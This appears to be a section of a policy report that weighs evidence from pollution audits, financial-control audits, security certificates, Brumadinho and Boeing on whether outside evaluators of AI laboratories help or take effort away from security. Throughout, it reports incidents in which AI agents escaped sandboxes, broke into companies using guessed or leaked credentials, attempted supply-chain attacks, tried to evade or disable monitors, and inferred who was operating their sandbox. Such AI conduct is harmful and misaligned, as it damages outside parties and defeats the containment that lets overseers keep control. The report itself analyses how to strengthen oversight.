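Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Plants chose and paid their own auditors. The rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the regulator disqualify anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

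The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions. Half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
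- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Repeat measurements at plants under the old system showed that the share of readings auditors reported as legal was about 29 percentage points too high across all pollutants. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the repeat measurements were over it. Auditors seem to have invented readings that would pass without attracting attention, since 73 per cent of theirs fell just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat measurements.

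The new rules cut this false reporting by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

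The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and generally stayed above the limits. These plants faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where they found pollution just above it.

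Better outside audits therefore led plants to control their own pollution better, apparently because the regulator punished the worst offenders. More frequent inspections alone may achieve less. In a related experiment, they improved compliance only modestly and at high cost, according to a summary of the research grant on Grantome.

The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, although auditors' reported readings rose sharply when pay for accuracy began. It also compared good audits with bad ones rather than with no audits, and did not test whether a plant would neglect its own controls once it had a reliable auditor. The evidence still led Gujarat's regulator to issue guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

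### Audits of companies' financial controls

American financial reporting provides a closer test of whether a company can do without an outside check on its controls. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires managers of public companies to assess their own controls over financial reporting. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls, but many smaller companies are exempt from this requirement. Researchers can therefore compare companies whose controls are audited with companies that only assess their own.

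Outside auditors often miss serious weaknesses. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, cites a study of companies that later had to correct their published accounts. Auditors had given 34 per cent of these companies an adverse opinion on their controls in the year before the accounts were wrong or while they were wrong. The other 66 per cent had received a favourable opinion, which the auditors revised only after the problem became public. In 2013 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board disclosed that 15 per cent of the control audits it had inspected were ineffective (Schroeder and Shepardson, 2016, *Do SOX 404 Control Audits and Management Assessments Improve Overall Internal Control*).

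Outside audits can be worth having even if they give a warning at only a third of the companies. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of those companies wrongly reported that their controls worked and did not repair them, which the researchers link to $719 million in lower operating performance. Investors also took longer to learn of the problems, which delayed a fall of $935 million in the companies' value. All the exempt companies saved money, but only shareholders of the minority that misreported bore the costs. An outside audit is therefore most valuable at the few companies that have something to hide or have not noticed a problem, and nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

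Other comparisons found less benefit. In a study reported by Accounting Today, 20 per cent of financial reports from companies that did not comply with section 404 needed correcting, against 14.5 per cent from companies that did. Other differences between the companies explained much of the gap. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues studied a later exemption for low-revenue companies in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers*. They found no evidence that controls or financial reports got worse, and few of the exempt companies bought the audit voluntarily.

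Self-assessment also seems to have helped on its own. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* examined companies worth less than $150 million. After managers at the exempt companies had to assess their own controls, the likelihood of material misstatements fell more at those companies than at slightly larger ones that were not exempt. This suggests that small companies can get much of the benefit by examining themselves, as long as the law requires them to do it and publish the result.

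Even exempt companies have an outside auditor for their accounts, who must tell the company in writing about any serious control weakness they notice. These studies therefore compare more outside auditing with less, and provide little evidence about companies with none. An AI laboratory without an outside evaluator has no equivalent yearly audit of its test networks.

Control audits may also change the controls, for better or worse. Several members of company audit committees told GAO that the outside opinion brings rigour and discipline. Cunningham (2025) told a congressional committee that over two decades companies had come to have controls "designed for auditability rather than effectiveness". This was his judgement, not a measured result, but the same thing could happen at a laboratory. Its staff might keep well-organised records of every alarm because evaluators ask for them, but have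 nobody on duty with authority to stop a test.

### Whether strong controls go with less outside auditing

The audit risk model allows auditors to do less testing where a client's controls are strong. If they do, companies with better controls should pay lower audit fees, other things being equal.

Research is mixed on whether internal and outside audits substitute for each other. Hazami‐Ammar (2019) analysed survey responses from 2,160 internal auditors and found that outside audit fees were lower where internal audit was of high quality. This suggests that outside auditors relied on the internal work and did less themselves. But outside fees were higher where internal auditors worked more hours, perhaps because companies that bought more of one kind of audit also bought more of the other. *Internal audit and audit fees*, a study of the 300 largest companies in a stock market, also found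 higher outside fees at companies with an internal audit unit, and the relationship had strengthened since 2000.

The quality and quantity of internal auditing may explain the difference. A good internal audit unit saves the outside auditor some work, while a complicated or risky company needs more internal and outside auditing. The studies cannot fully separate these effects because internal auditors were not randomly assigned to companies.

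Even a clear link between better internal controls and lower audit fees would show that auditors can do less when a company does more. It would not justify cutting controls after hiring an auditor. A laboratory that drops its monitoring because METR is involved is assuming that it can do less when outsiders do more, which these studies do not test.

### Breaches at companies with security certificates

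Companies can also hire outsiders to check their computer security. Businesses that handle card payments must meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, and the largest usually have an assessor confirm that they do. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives an opinion on a service provider's controls. An ISO 27001 certificate covers how an organisation manages information security.

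The American retailer Target said its systems had passed the payment-card assessment in September 2013. About two months later, intruders entered its network with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor and took about 40 million card numbers. A Senate committee's staff report, *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), concluded that Target appeared to have ignored several automatic warnings from its own security software and to have left its most sensitive systems poorly isolated. Target learned of the breach from the Justice Department. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake when they let ExploitGym continue after the June alarm. In both cases, someone acting on the alarm could have stopped the intrusion faster than any certificate from the previous autumn.

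However, a breach at a certified company does not show that certification fails. Suppose that 2 per cent of 10,000 certified companies and 5 per cent of 1,000 uncertified ones suffer a breach in a year. Of the 250 breached companies, 200 would be certified, even though certified companies were less than half as likely to be breached. A useful study must therefore also count the companies in each group that were not breached.

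Verizon, which sells payment-card assessments, reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies its investigators had examined in ten years fully met the standard at the time of the breach. That finding may overstate the standard's value, because investigators who know that a company was breached look hard for a failure. Verizon also found that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant when it checked them within a year of passing. A certificate therefore shows that a company met the standard on the day of the assessment, but is much weaker evidence that it remained compliant in the following months.

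Good comparisons of breach rates are scarce for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, because public records of breaches rarely show which certificates the victims held. There is a comparison for Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that covers five basic controls, including firewalls, patching and access limits. The government has said that organisations with these controls in place make 92 per cent fewer claims on cyber insurance. Careful organisations are more likely to join, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the scheme. The ordinary certificate is also based on a self-assessment questionnaire, and only a higher tier includes hands-on testing by an outsider. The figure is therefore better evidence for the value of basic security than for the value of outside checks.

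### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron mine collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The mine's owner, Vale, had hired the German inspection firm TÜV SÜD, whose Brazilian subsidiary had declared the dam stable in 2018.

The firm had good reason to hesitate. A dam's safety factor is its strength divided by the load on it, so a dam with a factor of 1 is on the verge of failing. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated 1.09 for the most worrying kind of failure. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. According to Brazilian prosecutors, another consulting firm had refused to accept such a low figure, and Vale stopped using that firm for this work. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale of manipulating dam safety audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates. Vale settled for $55.9 million in 2023.

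Brazil's National Mining Agency concluded in November 2019 that Vale had also failed to report warning signs, including problems installing drains in the dam seven months before it collapsed. The agency said it could have required emergency measures if it had received accurate information. Vale thus controlled what the regulator was told, and it also chose and paid the inspector.

Vale still had offices and a canteen below the dam when it failed. No one can know whether Vale would have moved them if TÜV SÜD had refused to sign off on the dam, but a refusal would have given the regulator and Vale's own managers a reason to ask whether it should. In this case, a favourable report may have taken the place of moving the buildings, though Vale apparently had enough information to move them without any inspector.

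### Aircraft certification at Boeing

A failure at Boeing shows what can happen when a regulator delegates its checks to the company being checked. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing's employees did so for the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

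The FAA handed over more of the work to Boeing as the project went on. By November 2016, Boeing's authorised employees were responsible for 79 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans. By then Boeing had also made MCAS considerably more powerful than originally designed, and key FAA staff did not know. In 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's safety work was adequate.

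The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA still depended on the company for their careers. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the responding employees with delegated powers reported undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

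The weak point in this case was that too little of the checking came from outside, so the case is hard to use as an argument against outside evaluators. It does count against an outside overseer that hands its work to the company and stops following the details. It is also a warning about relying on internal audit alone, although an audit unit that reports to the board is better protected than engineers who report to the managers of the project they are certifying.

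Embedded evaluators work inside the company but someone else employs them, unlike the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. They could still come to depend on the company they evaluate. At OpenAI, Apollo Research needs the company's approval to talk to staff, so it may have trouble learning of a late design change that nobody mentions, just as the FAA had trouble learning of changes to MCAS.

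### What would have to carry over to AI laboratories

In Gujarat, auditors could report truthfully without losing the client. Vale's inspectors had no such protection. Embedded evaluators at AI laboratories have only part of it, because even those who take no fee need the laboratory to give them access. Unlike in Gujarat, no regulator assigns them at random, and doing so would be harder because few organisations can do the work and each needs months to learn how a laboratory operates. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex settings like this.

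In Gujarat, the auditors' pollution readings were also checked by repeating the measurements. At an AI laboratory, a second team could likewise repeat some of an evaluator's checks on network connections without notice. Checking a judgement about a model's intentions this way would be much harder, because two competent evaluators can read the same transcript differently. The lessons from Gujarat therefore apply better to audits of basic security, where a test has a clear answer, than to evaluations of alignment.

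The plants changed their behaviour because they could lose their electricity supply over bad results. An AI laboratory faces little threat of that kind, even under the Illinois audit law. If laboratories respond to incentives as the plants did, more accurate reports without heavier penalties might affect their reputations more than their security. Public embarrassment could partly substitute for a penalty, but only if evaluators can publish their findings.

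Pollution is also easier to detect than an escaped agent. A dirty plant usually pollutes every day, so three visits a year can reveal it. Break-ins like those by Anthropic's models are rare among test runs, and a test network can change overnight. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run cleaner that day, and a laboratory could similarly improve its practices just before a visit.

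## Whether outside assurance takes effort away from security

Gujarat's new rules made pollution auditors more honest, but even an honest evaluator could make an AI laboratory less secure by taking up the time of engineers who would otherwise be fixing vulnerabilities in the test network. Critics who would put basic security before outside assurance suspect that laboratories have too few expert staff and too little executive attention to do both.

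### What would show displacement

Security budgets would be the easiest evidence to collect. Critics' concerns would have some support if a laboratory's security spending fell, or grew more slowly than the company, after outside evaluators began work. Staff hours would be better evidence, because a rich laboratory may still be unable to hire an engineer who understands both networks and AI agents.

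Repair times would be better still, since they measure results. They could include how many days a laboratory takes to close an open route to the internet after it is reported, or how long a test continues after an alarm. On 19 July OpenAI's responders took more than five hours to begin shutting down the ExploitGym runs. If such delays grew longer at laboratories that took in evaluators and shorter at those that did not, a likely explanation would be that outside assurance had taken effort away from security.

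Comparing one laboratory before and after it brings in outside evaluators would not be enough to show whether they take effort away from security. The incidents of 2026 led companies to do more about security and to invite more evaluators within a few months, so both could rise together even if evaluators took a lot of the security team's time. Repair times can also lengthen when nobody is working any less, for example because a new tool finds ten times as many flaws and the queue grows.

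Neither Khlaaf's remarks nor Hermes's second-hand account of security professionals' complaints includes a measurement of whether outside assurance takes effort away from security. The figures Anthropic has released since August are single counts of staff moved and flaws fixed, with no earlier figures for comparison. A laboratory may have that comparison in its own files, but these public figures neither show that assurance takes effort away from security nor rule it out.

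### The money and the people

ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest $1 billion or more in embedded evaluation, or roughly $200 million a year each. It calls this a rounding error beside Accenture's revenue of $18.72 billion in the three months to the end of May. Anthropic hardly needs to cut its security budget to pay for evaluators either, since its stock market debut on 19 November raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

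Other evaluators have also attracted money. CNBC (2026) reported that METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Donors may pay commitments over several years, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The table adds figures on government institutes from The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* and on Faculty from eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026).

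| Evaluator | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty (Accenture) | At least $1 billion each expected from Accenture and Anthropic over five years | Over 400 AI specialists, not all in safety |
| METR | About $71 million in commitments | Fewer than 50 full-time |
| UK AISI | £360 million from the government | About 100 |
| CAISI (United States) | About $10 million in 2026 | Not given |
| Vals AI, a company that builds tests of AI models | $40 million funding round in August | Roughly 30, up from eight |

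METR takes no money from AI companies, so its $71 million did not come out of a laboratory's security budget. Evaluators funded by donations or public money could weaken a laboratory's security mainly by hiring people the laboratory needs or by taking up its staff's time.

Outside evaluators do attract skilled people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than private companies. One recruit, the computer scientist Xander Davies, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco and now leads a team that attacks models' safeguards. A laboratory could have employed him in security, but it might instead have had him build a product. The evaluators are also small compared with the leading laboratories, which CNBC describes as employing thousands of people.

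Evaluators also take up the time of people who stay at the laboratory. Employees have to set up the evaluators' accounts, find records, answer questions and check drafts for confidential material. Suppose each of METR's six people at Anthropic occupied one Anthropic employee full time. Those six employees would equal 4 per cent of the 150 engineers whom Anthropic moved to security in August. The diversion would do much more harm if every question went to the same few engineers who maintain the test environments, and a company-wide average would not show this. Even then, in the earlier illustration of a laboratory that relaxes, the diversion would have to raise the share of flaws the laboratory's own controls missed from 20 to 33 per cent to cancel the evaluator's benefit.

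Letting outsiders in creates security work, because the laboratory must issue, monitor and close accounts for each organisation it admits. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, has warned that every new route into a model is also an opportunity for theft, espionage or misuse, according to Bug.hr's *Sigurnosno testiranje umjetne inteligencije postaje noćna mora*. The biggest risks RUSI identifies include familiar problems such as stolen credentials, access that nobody cancels properly and users with too many privileges.

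Outside assurance and security can also conflict over what information to share. According to CNBC, two of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed over their handling of information believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators.

### Where Anthropic found its security staff

After the incidents, Anthropic took much of its extra security staff from teams that build its products and models. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company seconded 150 product engineers in August to focus primarily on security. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that by November the company had moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. These figures come from Anthropic and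 do not show how many people worked on containment.

Anthropic's staff reassignments are still the best evidence that outside assurance does not take effort away from security. When Anthropic hurried to secure its systems, it took people from product and model development, and the August group alone was three times the size of METR's full-time staff. If security and evaluation competed mainly with each other for staff, Anthropic would have had to take people from evaluation.

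The August move came before Anthropic had promised to host embedded evaluators, so it cannot show whether they displaced security work. The November move is more informative because by then Anthropic had appointed Faculty and METR's six people were at work. It suggests that a laboratory can host evaluators and expand its security effort at the same time, though the effort might have grown faster without them.

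Anthropic also gave its staff more time by postponing the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei described the delays as costly. Engineers can more easily help evaluators and fix security weaknesses at the same time if they don't also have to launch a model.

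#### What the extra staff were for

Many of the changes Anthropic announced in August were basic security measures. It said it was blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, retiring old services and reducing the number of accounts that could reach model weights or customer data. It moved its riskiest in-house hacking tests to stronger isolation, then had unreleased models try to break out so that staff could fix the weaknesses this exposed. Another change was a system that detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access, blocks it immediately and alerts the people overseeing the test. Anthropic had also paused some of its riskier training environments.

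In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes him as calling this representative of what AI tools are finding across the industry. The count doesn't measure how serious the flaws were, how long they had been open or how many remain, so it is no substitute for repair times. But if models can do much of the searching, security staff may become less of a bottleneck, though people would still have to check the repairs.

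Birchtree also notes that many companies with thousands of newly found flaws had already passed formal audits and employed their own attack teams. Those checks evidently left much security work undone.

Some of the November work addresses a different danger from the one in the incidents. Anthropic designed its new restricted computing clusters to make model weights harder to steal.

Amodei's September essay, which proposed embedded evaluators, also asked for ordinary engineering. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his four priorities for the extra time, with operational excellence first, followed by alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing. By operational excellence he meant monitoring, sandboxing, data management and training environments.

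Not all of his critics think he neglects such work. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that better engineering will be enough, including at Anthropic. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but finds even Anthropic's best standards "woefully inadequate".

#### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI says it paused work that did not meet its new security requirements and widened its monitoring. In October it described testing its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, including agents' attempts to evade or disable them, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. By pausing work, OpenAI gave up progress on its own models, which is different from turning evaluators away.

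Business Standard also reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are strengthening their in-house evaluations, so they have not handed their testing to outsiders. This is less reassuring about basic security, because in-house evaluations can also compete with it for staff.

### When security work interrupted evaluation

UK AISI provides the clearest example of a trade-off, and there security displaced evaluation. After its own incident the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how several of its teams, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, then worked on three changes:

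- tighter controls on internet access
- monitoring of tests while they run
- a reassessment of how it designs tests and the environments around them

On 1 October, about eight weeks after it reported the incident, the institute announced that it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations. It called this the first phase and said that work remained. Its experience supports the critics' premise that the two kinds of work draw on some of the same people. But it put security first without anyone telling it to give up evaluation permanently.

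Evaluators can also add to what laboratories know about containment. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a test, published in March, of whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. In April the institute reported that an agent sandboxed on its research platform had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite some countermeasures. In July the institute used advanced models to look for misconfigurations in the platform. This work is useful to anyone who runs such tests, though it did not prevent the institute's own incident, in which the agents were deliberately given internet access.

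The AI Security Institute has since turned to developers' practices. On 12 October its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices and controls that the institute considers most urgent. The institute offered to help the industry develop them and does not intend to make them compulsory. It is hard to argue that an evaluator distracts developers from security when it works on their controls, at least if they take its advice.

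### What prompted the repairs

Outside scrutiny could also have caused the repairs that critics fear it delays, though the dates suggest that it played a limited part in August. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. When Anthropic announced the 150 engineers and the new isolation on 31 August, it was still planning a review with METR. Anthropic said it changed its sandboxes because of its own evidence and evidence that OpenAI had shared.

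The incidents therefore look like the main cause of the August repairs. METR's upcoming review had a narrower effect, in that Anthropic found its January incident while preparing for it.

Reporters also put pressure on laboratories. According to KTVU, Google disclosed on 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. The model had guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. The inquiry may explain the timing of the disclosure, but it does not show whether Google had already fixed the test environment.

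SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular also fixed the fault in its environment after the incidents, notified those affected and later described further work on documenting and rechecking its environments. Anthropic now requires outside testers to use hardened sandboxes without internet access, monitor tests continuously and confirm whether each task is possible. In this case a laboratory was checking its evaluators' security, which took some staff time that it would not have needed without outside testers.

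The causes of the November measures are harder to separate. Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. That rules out a new incident, but the measures could still have been a delayed response to the summer's incidents. By then METR had been inside Anthropic for more than a month and had published an awkward finding about the speed of its research. The company had also just sold shares to the public, and its chief executive was asking legislators to impose similar duties on everyone. Any of these could have encouraged Anthropic to do more.

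### Whether the repairs have held

Incidents disclosed since September are only a weak test. Google's break-ins happened in May, before any of the August repairs. Transluce reported on 28 September (the date KTVU gives) that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. It did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, but the tactics resembled earlier activity that it had attributed to OpenAI in a similar period.

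If the agents were OpenAI's and the attempts came after its repairs, its containment had failed again. Neither is certain, and the date may be that of Transluce's report rather than of the attempts. The case does give supporters of outside assurance an example they lacked in July of an evaluator noticing suspicious activity by agents on the internet and making it public.

On the same day, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. In this case an internal control, the release decision, worked. But the company was worried about unauthorised behaviour, so it could not yet rely on the model's conduct to make up for a weak test environment.

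UK AISI also reported that day that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people install. If agents try to attack more often, repairs that were enough for the last model may be inadequate for the next.

KTVU lists no break-in by Anthropic's models after the July disclosure, but its list leaves out the January incident that Anthropic found in August. Anthropic's August repairs were little more than three months old in early December. If it was still detecting incidents as slowly as before, it could still have been unaware of an escape in September.

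The new monitoring should find an escape much sooner. METR or Faculty could check this during an unannounced test of the network connections by timing how long it takes someone to stop the run.
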